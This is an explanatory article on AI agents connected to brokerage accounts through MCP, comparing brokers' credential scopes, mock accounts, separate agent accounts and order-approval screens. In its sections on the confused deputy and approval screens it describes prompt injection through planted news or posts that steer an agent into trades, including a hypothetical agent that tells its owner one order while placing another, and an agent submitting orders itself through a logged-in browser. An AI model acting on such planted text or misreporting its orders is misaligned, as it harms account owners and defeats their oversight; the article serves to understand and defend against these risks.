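# AI Systems with Access to Brokerage and Other External Accounts: Least Privilege, Mock Brokers and the Step to Real Funds

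## What changes when an AI system can act on an account

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. A tool is a function of another program, such as a web search or a calendar, that the model can call during a task. In 2026 the tools began to include brokerage accounts. A broker holds a customer's securities account and sends orders to the market. A customer who connects an agent to such an account can ask in plain English what the portfolio holds or how it would fare if interest rates rose, and can also ask the agent to buy or sell securities. Depending on the broker, the agent either drafts the order for the customer to submit or places it directly.

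Inskip (2026), in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, opened funded accounts and connected them to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. By her count, seven of the 14 brokers she reviews had their own connection for AI agents as of 2 November 2026: Interactive Brokers, Webull, Robinhood, Public, tastytrade, Moomoo and TradeStation. TradeStation came first, in January. All seven had changed what they offer since her guide first appeared on 31 July, so a description of any one product can go out of date within weeks.

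All seven run an MCP server, which offers a service's functions to an AI agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented the standard as a replacement for the custom code that every new data source had required. The MCP documentation compares it to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use the same plug.

### From the sentence to the fill

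Suppose a customer types "buy $200 of" some stock into an AI app. The app, called the host in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects the customer, the model and the broker's MCP server. Under the protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the conversation, manages the connections and enforces consent. It asks the server for a list of tools and passes that list to the model with the customer's sentence.

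In June 2026, Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten tools that the model can choose from. For a $200 purchase, the model would probably call one to turn the company's name into a ticker symbol, another to fetch a quote, and a third to check whether the stock trades in fractions of a share. It might then simulate the order to collect any warnings before calling the tool that places it. The model decides that sequence, and it may also have to settle details that the customer's request leaves open. At $80 a share, $200 buys two and a half shares. Where fractions are unavailable, as in the autonomous mode that Interactive Brokers launched in October, the model chooses between two shares for $160 and three for $240 unless it asks the customer. The only outside check at this stage is the customer, who can word the request precisely or decide not to send it. The model may ask a question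 or decline the request, but nothing requires it to do either.

The tool call is a short structured message that gives the tool's name, the symbol, the side and the amount. The customer can stop the order at this point if the app allows it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can call them based on its own reading of the context. It adds that a human should always be able to deny a call, and that apps should show the customer the inputs before sending them. Elsewhere, the Model Context Protocol documentation requires hosts to obtain consent before any tool runs, but acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce this. In practice, whether the customer is asked depends on a setting. Inskip found that in Claude Desktop, a customer can choose whether each action on an Interactive Brokers account always runs, needs approval every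 time or never runs. A customer who picks "always" can no longer stop an order at this point.

A message that tells a tool to buy stock has exactly the same form as one that fetches the weather in New York, the running example in the Model Context Protocol specification. A server may attach a note on how a tool behaves, but the host must treat the note as untrusted unless it trusts the server. Any extra caution about orders has to come from the people who build the app and the server.

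Next the message reaches the MCP server, which runs on the broker's computers or, with tastytrade and one of Webull's options, on the customer's own. The server checks the credential, which is whatever proves that a service should accept a request. It must also validate the inputs, control access and limit how often the agent can call, and it can refuse on any of these grounds. A given server may do these things poorly. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), sets out gaps to close before anyone uses MCP where security is critical. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* highlights weak access controls, poor approval workflows and limited audit logging.

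The broker then runs its own checks. At TradeStation, the trading permissions and risk controls already on the account also apply to the agent. A broker can reject an order that the account cannot pay for. It can also hold an order until the customer confirms it, as Webull has done since 29 September for orders that come through its hosted server. But the broker cannot compare the order with the customer's request, because under MCP the full conversation stays with the host and the server receives only the context it needs. A broker that receives an order for $2,000 cannot know that the customer typed $200. A refusal may not be final, because the error normally goes back to the model as text, as the specification recommends, so that the model can correct the call and try again.

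An order that passes goes to an exchange or another trading venue, which matches it with a seller. This execution is called a fill. A market order takes whatever price is available, while a limit order waits for a stated price or better. Slippage is the difference between the expected price and the price obtained. If a share expected to cost $80 fills 40 cents higher, a buyer of two and a half shares pays one dollar more. Until the fill, the customer or the agent can still cancel the order, and the venue can halt trading in the stock. After the fill, the customer can only sell the shares at the new price, except in the rare cases where the exchange annuls the trade as an error. Disconnecting the agent is not the same as cancelling its orders. Inskip reports that at Interactive Brokers, an agent's pending and partly filled orders remain active after the customer revokes its access.

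### What the credential permits

What an agent can do in an account depends largely on which credential it uses. The crudest is the customer's own password, or a browser in which the customer has already logged in. An agent that uses a broker's website this way looks like the customer to the broker and can do whatever the customer can do there, which may include withdrawals. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue that it makes no sense to write security rules for individual clicks, because a click that opens a menu is much like one that sells a holding.

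An API key is a long string that identifies a program to a service, usually paired with a secret that works like a password. The customer creates both at the broker and stores them in a settings file. Webull's local server works this way, and tastytrade's server requires three credentials in the AI app's configuration file. Inskip considers it an advantage that Webull's key never leaves the customer's computer, and advises treating any brokerage key like a password. But an agent that can read files on that computer may also be able to read the key.

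Most of the hosted servers instead have the customer sign in through a browser, using the OAuth standard. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the exchange. The app first contacts the server without a credential. The server refuses the request, but its reply points to where the app can ask for permission and may list the permissions it needs. The app opens a browser window there, and the customer logs in on the broker's own screen and approves. The broker then returns a one-time code, which the app exchanges for an access token that it sends with every later request. The AI company never sees the password, and the token works only on the server for which the broker issued it.

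An access token often comes with a refresh token, which lets the app get a new access token without involving the customer. WorkOS's *Step-up authentication for AI agents* (2026), a vendor blog post, describes an access token that lasts an hour and a refresh token that lasts far longer. Throughout that time every call has the same level of trust, so a request to sell every holding looks as authorized as a request to check the balance. A thief with a copy of the token can send requests that appear legitimate. For that reason, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens and, for apps that cannot store a secret securely, requires a new refresh token at each renewal.

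A credential's scope is the list of actions and accounts it permits. For a brokerage account, the most important permissions are to read, trade and withdraw. Reading exposes private information but moves no money. Trading can lose money, and withdrawal can send it to somebody else. The permissions can cover different accounts. Interactive Brokers ties each authorization to a single account, while Robinhood lets an agent trade in one account and read all of them. A request outside the scope should be refused, after which the app may ask the customer to approve a wider scope. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the app then requests its old permissions along with the new ones, so permissions tend to accumulate unless somebody removes them.

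Inskip's comparison includes only connections that don't let an agent withdraw or transfer money out. Some related products allow more: Public's disclosure for its Agentic Brokerage, which runs a strategy unattended once the customer has approved it, lists money transfers among the things an agent can do, and a separate Robinhood service gives an agent a virtual credit card number. Even when withdrawals are banned, an outsider can still take money from the account through trades. Someone who already owns a thinly traded stock profits when other people's agents buy it at a raised price, and the loss looks like an ordinary bad trade on the customer's statement.

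### Two things called a sandbox

Brokers often call their practice services sandboxes, but security engineers use the word for a code sandbox, an isolated place where the agent's own code runs. A code sandbox limits what that code can reach but does not change what a credential permits. A mock broker, also called a "demo" or "paper account", accepts orders in a broker's format but moves no real money. It is one kind of mock execution environment, a stand-in for a real tool or account in which an agent's actions have no outside effect. An imitation mailbox is another.

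A code sandbox and a mock broker guard against different accidents. An agent in a flawless sandbox can still spend everything in an account if it has a live trading token and a connection to the broker, because a purchase is a message over a connection that the sandbox allows. Connecting an agent only to a mock broker keeps the money safe, but if the agent runs unconfined on a laptop, it can still damage the files there.

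A customer can also end up connected to a live account by default. Webull's local server connects to the mock broker unless the customer changes the setting, while tastytrade's connects to the live account. According to Inskip, the firm chose this deliberately because its mock broker cannot supply market data, and people would learn to override a default without quotes without reading it. That reasoning is respectable, but a careless first experiment at tastytrade involves real money.

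### The same model, with and without the account

A model makes much the same mistakes whether or not it can trade, but when it can trade, they can lose money. Inskip gave Claude a forecast that USO, a fund that follows the price of oil, would rise from $127.66 to $140 within two weeks. She asked it for a bull call spread, a pair of options that gains value if the price rises. Claude compared two expiry dates a week apart, found that the spread was almost the same price on both ($2.77 and $2.79), and chose the later one, partly because it bought "an extra week of time for the same cost". Given that forecast, the earlier date was the better choice. Inskip estimates that if USO had reached $140 on 13 August, the later spread would have been worth about $6.30 and the earlier one about $8.30. An option contract normally covers 100 shares, so the mistake would have reduced the gain by about $200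 per contract.

In a chat window, an error like this produces a bad paragraph, which the reader may or may not believe, but a system with an order tool can turn it into a position in the account. In Inskip's test, the error got only as far as a draft, which she then checked. Claude's other reason for the later date, that far more of those contracts were outstanding, was sound. This is a single anecdote, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. The possible loss depends on what the account is allowed to hold. Stock bought with $200 in cash can lose at most $200, whereas some options strategies, as Robinhood warns, can lose more than the customer put in.

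Account access also changes who has a reason to mislead the model. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* suggests that customers ask an agent to look at news and social sentiment and build a case for and against a stock. Strangers write the news and the social posts. *SoK*, a survey of agents that hold financial credentials (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes how an attacker could hide an instruction to trade inside such a text. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an agent reads text planted by someone else and follows it as if its owner had written it. The survey notes that the attacker has a financial motive, because they can profit from the trade. Training a model to ignore such text gives only partial protection. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a safeguard correctly refuses 99 times in 100, an attacker can search for the one case where it fails.

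An agent can also act quickly and repeatedly. Another of Robinhood's sample requests is to buy $100 of a stock every time it falls 2% or more in a day. That single request sets up an open-ended series of orders, and the agent would keep buying in a long decline. Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies can move quickly and may be hard to monitor or stop in real time.

An agent may also repeat an order by accident if the reply to the first one gets lost. A request is idempotent if sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once, and TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes the NSA guidance to the effect that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency. Calling the weather tool twice is harmless, but a repeated order could leave the customer who wanted $200 of a stock with $400 of it, unless the broker's own system recognises the duplicate.

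The last change is that the AI company receives the customer's financial data, which is easy to overlook because no money moves. A hosted AI service can answer questions about a portfolio only if the customer's positions are sent to the company that runs it. At Robinhood, the agent can read account numbers, balances, transactions and watchlists across every account the customer holds there, and the customer assumes the risk of whatever the AI company does with the data. The AI company can see both the order and the conversation behind it, while the broker sees only the order.

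How much of this applies depends on how much the agent does alone. Mao and colleagues distinguish four kinds of agent. An advisory agent only makes recommendations. A supervised agent carries out approved types of transaction within strict limits. A delegated agent acts within a policy that people review from time to time. A fully autonomous agent is given only goals and constraints. They think the risks change in kind once an agent is delegated or autonomous. That seems right for losses, but the threshold is too high for privacy, because an advisory agent with read access already sends out the details of the whole portfolio.

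### The confused deputy

The problem of a program using its authority for the wrong person is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that turns a programmer's text into something a machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler used its own permission to overwrite the billing information with debugging output.

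Hardy did not blame the code that wrote the output, which had been correct when it was written. The problem was that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which one it was using. A new system call let it switch between them, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are a kind of key that both identifies a file and authorizes the holder to write to it. A user who wanted output in a file would have had to give the compiler a key to that file, and this user presumably had no key to the billing file.

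A trading agent has the customer's authority and reads text from many sources, including strangers. If it places an order because of a stranger's post, the broker still receives a valid token from the right customer. (The Model Context Protocol documents use "confused deputy" for a narrower fault, in which an attacker exploits an intermediary server to obtain a token without the user's consent.) The agent's case is harder than the Tymshare compiler's. The user at Tymshare got the compiler to do something that no customer should have been able to do, so a better permission system could have refused. Someone who writes a hostile post asks the agent to buy a stock, which is what the customer connected it to do. Tighter permissions can restrict which stocks it buys and how much, but within those limits a purchase the customer wanted looks the same as one a stranger wanted.

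The same applies to other kinds of accounts. An agent with a payment card can spend money because a stranger suggested it. An agent with access to a mailbox reads whatever anyone sends, can reply in the owner's name, and may find password-reset links for the owner's other accounts. WorkOS gives the example of a cloud service where the token that lets an agent read a dashboard also lets it delete an environment.

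People who accept that customers will connect agents to brokerage accounts disagree about how to make it safe. Some would let the agent trade alone in a separate account, so that it can lose only the money in that account. Others want a person to submit every order, so that the person can delete a mistaken draft before it becomes a trade. Others, drawing on computer security, rely on narrow credentials and on limits that the model cannot change and that apply whether or not anyone is watching. Still others think an agent should start on a mock broker and get real funds only after it has behaved well there.

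## The case for letting an agent trade alone in a separate account

An agent that needs approval for every order can trade only when its owner is available to respond. People who let agents trade unattended think this loses most of the benefit. One use that Robinhood suggests is a strategy that looks for opportunities while the customer sleeps. If the agent finds one and has to wait until morning for approval, the price may well have moved. Interactive Brokers suggests a rule that closes any stock position once it falls 15% below what the customer paid, which is little use if the sale has to wait for a reply.

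Proponents would control the risk by limiting the agent's money without restricting its orders. The customer opens a separate account, moves in a sum they can afford to lose, and lets the agent trade only there. Someone who puts in $500 can pick a poor model, write a careless instruction and ignore the account for a month, and still lose no more than $500.

The same person could have put $500 into one volatile stock on a friend's tip, and no broker would have stopped them. Vlad Tenev, Robinhood's chief executive, said in November that regular investors should have access to more opportunities (New York Times, *Robinhood's C.E.O. Says He Shouldn't Decide What You Can Trade*, 2026). He was not talking about agents, but the principle extends to them, since adults who are free to make bad trades should also be free to choose a program that makes them. Robinhood also argues that agents and data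 libraries give customers tools comparable to Wall Street's (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026).

The argument from choice is good, but it depends on customers knowing how much they can lose. If they can lose more than they deposited, they are taking a larger risk than the one they agreed to.

### Robinhood's Agentic account

Robinhood (2026) launched Agentic Trading on 27 May as a beta for stocks only. The customer connects an outside agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and opens an Agentic account, an individual investing account that starts empty. The agent can read the customer's other accounts but can trade only in this one. Robinhood added options next and then crypto in August, when it promised that agents would trade "using only the funds you deposit" (quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*). By mid-November, according to the comparison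 site Finder, an agent could place long orders in stocks, options and crypto, but could not place multi-leg options orders or transfer, stake or lend crypto.

The customer gets a push notification whenever the agent trades, can follow gains and losses in the app, and can disconnect the agent with one tap. Robinhood also promised that its support staff could review what the customer had asked for and what the agent had done. It did not explain how this would work with an outside agent, whose conversation with the customer Robinhood would not normally see.

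At launch, agents were supposed to preview orders with the customer "when appropriate". Robinhood has since added an approvals setting. When it is on, the agent only proposes a trade, and the customer places it in the Robinhood app. Inskip found in early November that the setting was off by default for outside agents and that some customers did not have it yet. Robinhood says certain trades may still need approval even when the setting is off.

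Approvals are on by default for Robinhood Agents, the built-in version that Robinhood (2026) announced on 29 September. The customer names the agent, opens a dedicated account for it and chooses a model, with no outside app to connect. Roberts wrote that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week. Robinhood itself said only that the agents were "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers", and the rollout was still going on in November. At the end of October, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* still listed Loops, the standing instructions meant to run a strategy around the clock, as coming soon. Without Loops, a customer who wanted an agent to work through the night had to connect one from outside and schedule it.

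The different defaults make some sense. Robinhood describes the people who connect their own agents as tech-savvy, and many of them probably want the autonomy. The built-in version is for anyone, including people who have never used an AI agent and may never open the settings. But the outside agents, which Robinhood knows least about, are the ones that trade without approval unless the customer changes the setting.

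### How many people use it

Robinhood had more than 150,000 customers with agentic accounts by 29 September. On 27 October Tenev told investors that the accounts held more than $250 million. According to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the call, he pointed out that the accounts start from zero, so customers had chosen to move that money in. By mid-November Finder was citing Robinhood figures of about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion in trading volume.

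Dividing $250 million by 200,000 customers gives an average of about $1,250. The two figures may not come from the same day, and a few large accounts could raise the average, but it is consistent with people using money they can afford to lose. Robinhood (2026) counted 28.9 million funded customers at the end of October. About 0.7% of them had an agentic account, and these accounts held less than 0.1% of the assets on the platform.

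Robinhood announced in September that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, a figure that has been widely repeated. These uses cannot be trades, although Roberts described the agents as "transacting" that often. Even if all $1.6 billion of volume since May had changed hands in a single day, 30 million trades would have averaged only about $53 each. The figure works out to some 200 tool calls per account per day, most of which presumably fetch quotes and balances.

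None of this shows whether the agents make money. The Information wrote in July that it was probably too early for market makers, the trading firms that pay Robinhood for its customers' orders, to judge how well agents trade. Agents' orders may be harder to profit from if agents react to news faster than people do, and Robinhood may then earn less on them. But if the agents' strategies are easy to anticipate, market makers may find the orders more attractive, presumably at the customers' expense.

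### A stricter version and a looser one

Interactive Brokers launched Autonomous Trading on 21 October. The agent trades in an AI Partition, a separate part of an individual account, and only after the customer has approved at least ten of its trades. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* lists the restrictions. The customer funds the partition with cash from the parent account, up to a limit, and cannot move existing holdings into it, so the agent cannot sell them. The agent can trade eligible stocks and equity options, but it cannot use margin, sell short, or buy fractional shares, penny stocks or Canadian stocks. Interactive Brokers also says it limits how fast an agent can submit orders.

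The ban on penny stocks probably protects the account more than it seems to, because penny stocks are the obvious choice for an outsider who wants to profit from other people's agents.

Every order in the partition expires at the end of the day, so an agent that follows the 15% rule with a stop order must place it again each morning. An unattended agent can easily do this job, which a person would find tedious. Interactive Brokers offers the feature only for individual accounts without margin, and excludes joint, retirement and advisor-managed accounts. At the end of November, it planned to offer the feature through its US, Australian, Irish and Singapore companies and was not accepting new sign-ups from clients of its UK company.

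In Public's Agentic Brokerage, the customer describes a strategy in plain English and approves it once, and the agent then carries it out on a schedule or whenever certain conditions occur. According to Inskip, Public warns customers that it will not alert them before a transaction or wait for their confirmation, and that nobody can reverse a transaction. The agents can trade stocks, funds, options, crypto, bonds and, since 24 September, contracts on the outcome of events.

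Since 15 October, Public has let customers open a separate account for MCP connections and automated strategies, but it does not require one. It also does not say whether a customer can restrict an MCP connection to that account. A customer who runs an agent in the main account accepts unattended trading without the separate account's limit on losses, which is supposed to make such trading tolerable.

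More firms are entering the market. The crypto exchange Coinbase has brought trading to ChatGPT, according to Benzinga's *Coinbase Brings Trading to ChatGPT. Is Robinhood Facing a New Rival?* (24 November 2026).

### Does the deposit limit the loss?

Suppose the customer deposits $5,000 and the agent uses it to buy stocks outright. A share price cannot fall below zero, so the customer can lose at most $5,000. The same is true of crypto and of options that the agent buys.

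Now suppose the account can also borrow on margin, which means the broker lends it money with the customer's holdings as security. With a $5,000 deposit and a $5,000 loan, the account buys $10,000 of stock. If the stock falls 60%, it is worth $4,000. Selling it and paying the proceeds to the broker leaves a debt of $1,000, so the customer has lost $6,000 on a deposit of $5,000.

In general, with a deposit *D* and a loan *L*, the customer loses more than the deposit once the price falls by more than *D*/(*D* + *L*), which is 50% in this example. A broker would normally demand more money or sell the stock well before then, but it cannot sell at yesterday's price if the stock opens far lower after bad news. Short selling is worse, because someone who borrows a share and sells it at $50 has to buy it back at whatever it then costs.

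The deposit is therefore a true limit only if the product does not allow borrowing. Interactive Brokers rules out margin and short selling in the partition. Robinhood's agents can place only long orders, so they cannot sell short, but the company's support and product pages for agentic trading neither offer nor exclude margin. The promise to use only deposited funds suggests that the agent cannot borrow. Robinhood does lend to its customers, though, with $22.9 billion outstanding at the end of October, so it would be sensible to check whether the Agentic account is set up for margin before depositing money. Inskip gives no rule on margin for Public's agents.

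Even where the limit holds, it is a poor guide to how much the customer is likely to lose. A broad stock fund is very unlikely to go to zero, whereas an option can expire worthless within days. An unattended agent can also lose much of an account gradually, without any crash. Suppose it buys and sells the whole balance once every trading day and loses 0.2% each time to the gap between buying and selling prices. After 250 trading days, $5,000 would have shrunk to about $3,030, though none of the hundreds of notifications sent to the customer would have been alarming on its own.

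The limit on losses also changes with the balance. If the agent turns $5,000 into $8,000, it can then lose $8,000 unless the owner takes the gains out. More seriously, the owner can keep adding money. An owner who deposits $1,000 at the start of each month and loses it by the end has lost $12,000 after a year, although the agent never had more than $1,000 to lose at one time.

None of the tools that Robinhood listed in June made deposits, so the agent could not use them to top up the account itself. Interactive Brokers caps the funding of its partition. The closest Robinhood has come to a reply is Tenev's remark that customers choose to move the money in. That is a fair reply for the first deposit but a weaker one for later deposits, because people who have lost money often put in more to win it back.

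### Losses and exposures outside the account

A customer might keep $500 in an Agentic account and $200,000 elsewhere at Robinhood. The agent can read both, so depositing less in the Agentic account does not reduce what a leak would reveal. Robinhood warns that once customers share data with an AI provider, the data leaves Robinhood's security environment and falls under that provider's terms.

There is a reasonable case for letting the agent see everything. Robinhood suggests asking it to look for concentration risk, meaning too much money in one company or industry, and an agent that cannot see the main account might buy more chip stocks for somebody who already owns too many. But customers who only want a small experiment don't need to give it that much access. Robinhood's agentic credit card, launched on the same day, by default shows the agent no other Robinhood account information.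 Narrower access is possible for trading too, since Interactive Brokers already authorizes one account at a time.

Running the agent also costs money, and the fees do not depend on the size of the deposit. Robinhood sells data services for its built-in agents at $5 to $30 a month after a free first month. It also charges for model use, except for one OpenAI model that is free until the end of the year. Company executives told Roberts that the cost of using the agents would be negligible for most transactions. That may be true of the model fees, but a $10 monthly data subscription comes to $120 a year, so on an average account of $1,250 the agent would have to earn almost 10% a year before the customer made anything.

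An agent's open orders at Interactive Brokers stay active after the customer revokes its access. The loss still can't exceed the deposit, because the partition holds only cash and what the agent bought with it, but the orders can use money that the customer thought was safe. This risk is limited because the orders expire at the end of the day. Robinhood presents disconnecting the agent as the way to pause trading, but its support page has no rule for orders that are still open. The safest course at either broker is to disconnect the agent first, so that it can't place new orders, and then cancel any that are pending.

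A separate account confines only agents that use the official connection. Interactive Brokers warns that customers who link AI providers, "including browser-based and similar agents", give them full control of the account without limits. Read literally, the warning would also apply to the separate account, which contradicts the rest of the company's description. The warning makes most sense if it refers to an agent working through a browser where the customer has already logged in. Such an agent could trade in the main account and might be able to move more cash into the separate one.

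Brokers do not really claim that customers can forget about the account. Robinhood advertises agents as a team that never sleeps, but it makes customers responsible for monitoring their positions. They can turn off a Loop or disconnect an agent at any time, which helps only if they notice that something has gone wrong. That hardly matters for a few hundred dollars in cash, because the small deposit already limits the loss. Leaving the account alone becomes less reasonable as the sum grows.

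The argument from adult choice also covers only the customer's own money. Roberts suggests that agents might confer with one another and move into or out of an asset together, which could make prices more volatile for everyone. Agents currently trade with too little money to do that to the whole market. The $250 million in Robinhood's agentic accounts is less than 2% of the value of the stock its customers trade on an average day. But a small fraction of that sum would be enough to move the price of a single thinly traded stock.

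## The case for having a person submit every order

An agent without the power to trade can still read the portfolio, compare prices and fill in every field of an order, and a person can then decide whether to send it. A mistake in the draft costs nothing until somebody submits it. Inskip ranks Interactive Brokers first of the seven partly because she would rather delete a bad draft than own a bad trade. A separate account only limits the loss from a bad order, whereas a person who reads the order first may stop it.

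Submitting every order personally takes the customer's time and attention. An agent that detects a falling stock at three in the morning can only draft an order. *How to Connect Claude AI and ChatGPT to Your IBKR Account* (Praissman, 2026) explains Interactive Brokers' version of this arrangement, and the first reader to comment asked for an account that would buy and sell automatically whenever his indicator gave a signal. Supporters of manual submission accept that it rules out such uses.

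### Three brokers that ask first

Interactive Brokers let customers connect Claude on 1 June. *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude* (Chmiel, 2026) placed this launch between two others from the preceding days. IG Australia had given ChatGPT read-only access to its platform, and Robinhood had opened accounts in which an agent could trade on its own.

At Interactive Brokers, an agent's draft order, which the firm calls an instruction, appears in an AI Instructions tab on the orders and trades page. The tab has two buttons, "Reject" and "Review and Submit". The second opens an ordinary order ticket, where the customer can change the terms before sending it. The first version handled only stocks and funds, but FX News Group's *Interactive Brokers adds ChatGPT and Grok* reported that the firm had added options and futures later in June. Drafting remains the default, though qualified customers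 can now let an agent trade alone in a partition. Interactive Brokers warns that an instruction may not reflect what the customer wanted and makes the customer responsible for checking it.

Webull at first gave AI assistants more freedom to trade, then restricted it. From 4 August, according to TBBW Magazine's *Webull CEO*, connected assistants could place orders for supported products. The 16 September entry in Webull's *Change Logs* (2026) lists seven new order tools for the hosted server, covering stocks, options, futures, crypto, event contracts and algorithmic orders. Each tool creates an instruction that the customer must confirm in Webull's mobile or desktop app. Inskip dates this requirement from 29 September, so Webull probably documented it before it took effect. Webull's list of tools lets the agent look up and revoke pending instructions but includes no tool to confirm them. The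 requirement does not apply to Webull's local server or command-line tool, so an agent can still trade directly through either.

TradeStation promises not to send any order without the customer's explicit confirmation. Inskip counts this requirement as enforced and considers only Interactive Brokers stricter. It is less clear where the customer confirms. TradeStation's product page advertises trading "in a single chat box", and its *MCP Brings AI to Brokerage Accounts* (2026) describes prompts in Claude the first time the model uses each tool, which let the customer allow the tool once or always. Those prompts may be separate from the order confirmation. A customer should find out before relying on either, because the two kinds of approval offer different protection.

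### Whose screen the customer approves on

An approval prompt inside the AI app can give the user little basis for a decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some prompts that read "Allow this action?" with no context, as in ChatGPT Actions, and others that show the raw text of the call, which only technical users can judge.

Some agents ask for approval in the conversation itself. CrossTrade's guide to agents for the NinjaTrader trading platform suggests that the agent write out the planned order and wait for the customer to type "go". The guide says that the agent must not confirm on its own, but nothing enforces that rule if it is only text in the model's instructions. The same model writes the description, reads the reply and places the order. If a hostile web page has misled it, it may describe one order and place another, or treat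 an earlier "go" as approval for a new order.

Suppose a planted post leads an agent to tell its owner that it is buying ten shares of an index fund, while it actually drafts an order for 1,000 shares of an obscure company. In the chat, the owner reads about the index fund. On the broker's screen, the owner sees 1,000 shares of the obscure company, because the broker builds that screen from the order it received, and will send the same order to the market. An agent connected only through the broker's server cannot redraw the screen or press the button. (tastytrade's confirmation token lacks this property, since the agent can obtain and use it without a person.)

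The owner can also compare the order with the original request, which the broker does not see, and will probably notice an extra zero.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) studies the two features that make this work: an approval that covers only the exact action shown, and a display that the agent does not control. In its tests on 97 harmless tasks with simulated approvers, designs that tied approval to the exact action completed every task, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. This suggests that the protection need not disrupt ordinary work, although tests with simulated approvers can't show whether people would get bored with the prompts.

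Approval in the AI app also depends on the AI company's defaults, which can change. Anthropic announced in a 22 October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that most Claude apps would soon start new sessions in auto mode, which uses an automated check instead of asking the user about each action. The check may well stop some bad orders. But a customer who expects Claude to ask before each order could find that it no longer does, while the screens at Interactive Brokers and Webull stay the same.

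The broker's screen protects the account only if a person is using it. An agent that controls a browser where the customer is already logged in could press "Submit" itself. *Approve What, Exactly?* also observes that approval protects against only the effects it covers. Since 26 October, Webull's hosted server has also let an agent publish posts and comments under the customer's name, and Webull's list mentions no confirmation for those. A customer who rejects an order for a stock may not know that the agent has already recommended that stock to other Webull customers.

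### A valid order with a bad reason

The broker's screen accurately shows what an order would do, but the customer still has to judge whether it is a good idea. Inskip's test with USO, the oil fund, shows how hard that can be.

Claude drafted the bull call spread from her forecast that USO would rise from $127.66 to $140 within two weeks, a gain of 9.7%. It looked up how much movement option prices implied and worked out that this would be a move of about 0.8 standard deviations. It called the move real but not a given. Inskip agreed with the calculation but thought Claude should have turned it into odds, which she put at roughly one in five. (On the usual assumptions, that is the chance that USO *ends* the two weeks above $140. The chance that it touches $140 at some point is nearly twice as high.)

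A call option gives its owner the right to buy at a fixed price, the strike. Claude's spread consisted of buying a call with a $130 strike and selling one with a $140 strike. The sale reduces the position's cost but gives up any gain above $140. If USO is at $140 or higher at expiry, the spread is worth its maximum of $10 a share.

Before that date the position is worth less, because closing it means buying back the call that the customer sold. That call still has value because USO might keep rising, and it costs more when more time remains. The $130 call also gains value from extra time, but not as much, because USO is already well above its strike.

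Claude had a choice between options that expired on 14 August and on 21 August. Inskip worked out what each spread would be worth if USO reached $140 on 13 August:

| Expiry | Cost per share | Time left on 13 August | Value per share at $140 | Gain per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | $2.77 | 1 day | about $8.30 | about $553 |
| 21 August | $2.79 | 8 days | about $6.30 | about $351 |

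Claude chose 21 August partly because it thought the extra week was free. That would have been a good reason for somebody buying a single call, who only benefits from more time. In a spread, the customer also sells an option, and the extra week benefits its buyer.

The later date does allow for a delay. If USO had not reached $140 until 18 August, the earlier spread would already have expired, perhaps worthless. A customer unsure of the timing might reasonably accept a smaller gain in exchange for another week. But Claude did not present the extra week as a trade-off, and the user's forecast had a deadline.

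The draft arrived in the AI Instructions tab, labelled as coming from Claude, and would lapse after seven days. Nothing on the ticket was wrong. It had the right fund, two sensible strikes and a real expiry date. To catch the mistake, a reviewer had to read Claude's reasoning in the other app and know how a spread behaves before expiry. Inskip has 15 years of experience in brokerage and trading, but a customer who uses an agent because options are confusing would probably have pressed "Submit".

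Another flaw could be found more easily, by comparing prices. Claude set the limit price at $2.80, slightly above both prices it had quoted, so its figures assumed a cheaper purchase than the one it proposed. The difference was only a few dollars per contract.

Readers can miss simple arithmetic errors too. TradeStation's February guide shows Claude proposing a position on Nvidia with a maximum profit of $488, or $4.88 a share, if the stock ends the week at $185. The guide gives the break-even range as $180.12 to $189.44, but the upper end should be $185 plus $4.88, or $189.88. The error may have been Claude's or may have been introduced later, but it appeared in the broker's own demonstration.

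### How well people review what an agent proposes

Most of the evidence comes from programmers, because coding agents have used permission prompts for longer than trading agents have. None of the studies below had people review trades.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. But the approval rate alone cannot show fatigue, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were safe.

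Anthropic's experiment is more informative. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

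Anthropic ran this study to justify making the automated check the default, so it had a stake in the result. The testers were also working in a test environment on somebody else's project, and probably cared less about damage than they would have on their own. Still, about five in six missed the command early on, so fatigue cannot be the whole explanation.

People approve plans for whole tasks less readily, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and are easier to understand. People may also reject plans over matters of taste, so the figure does not measure how many dangerous plans they would catch.

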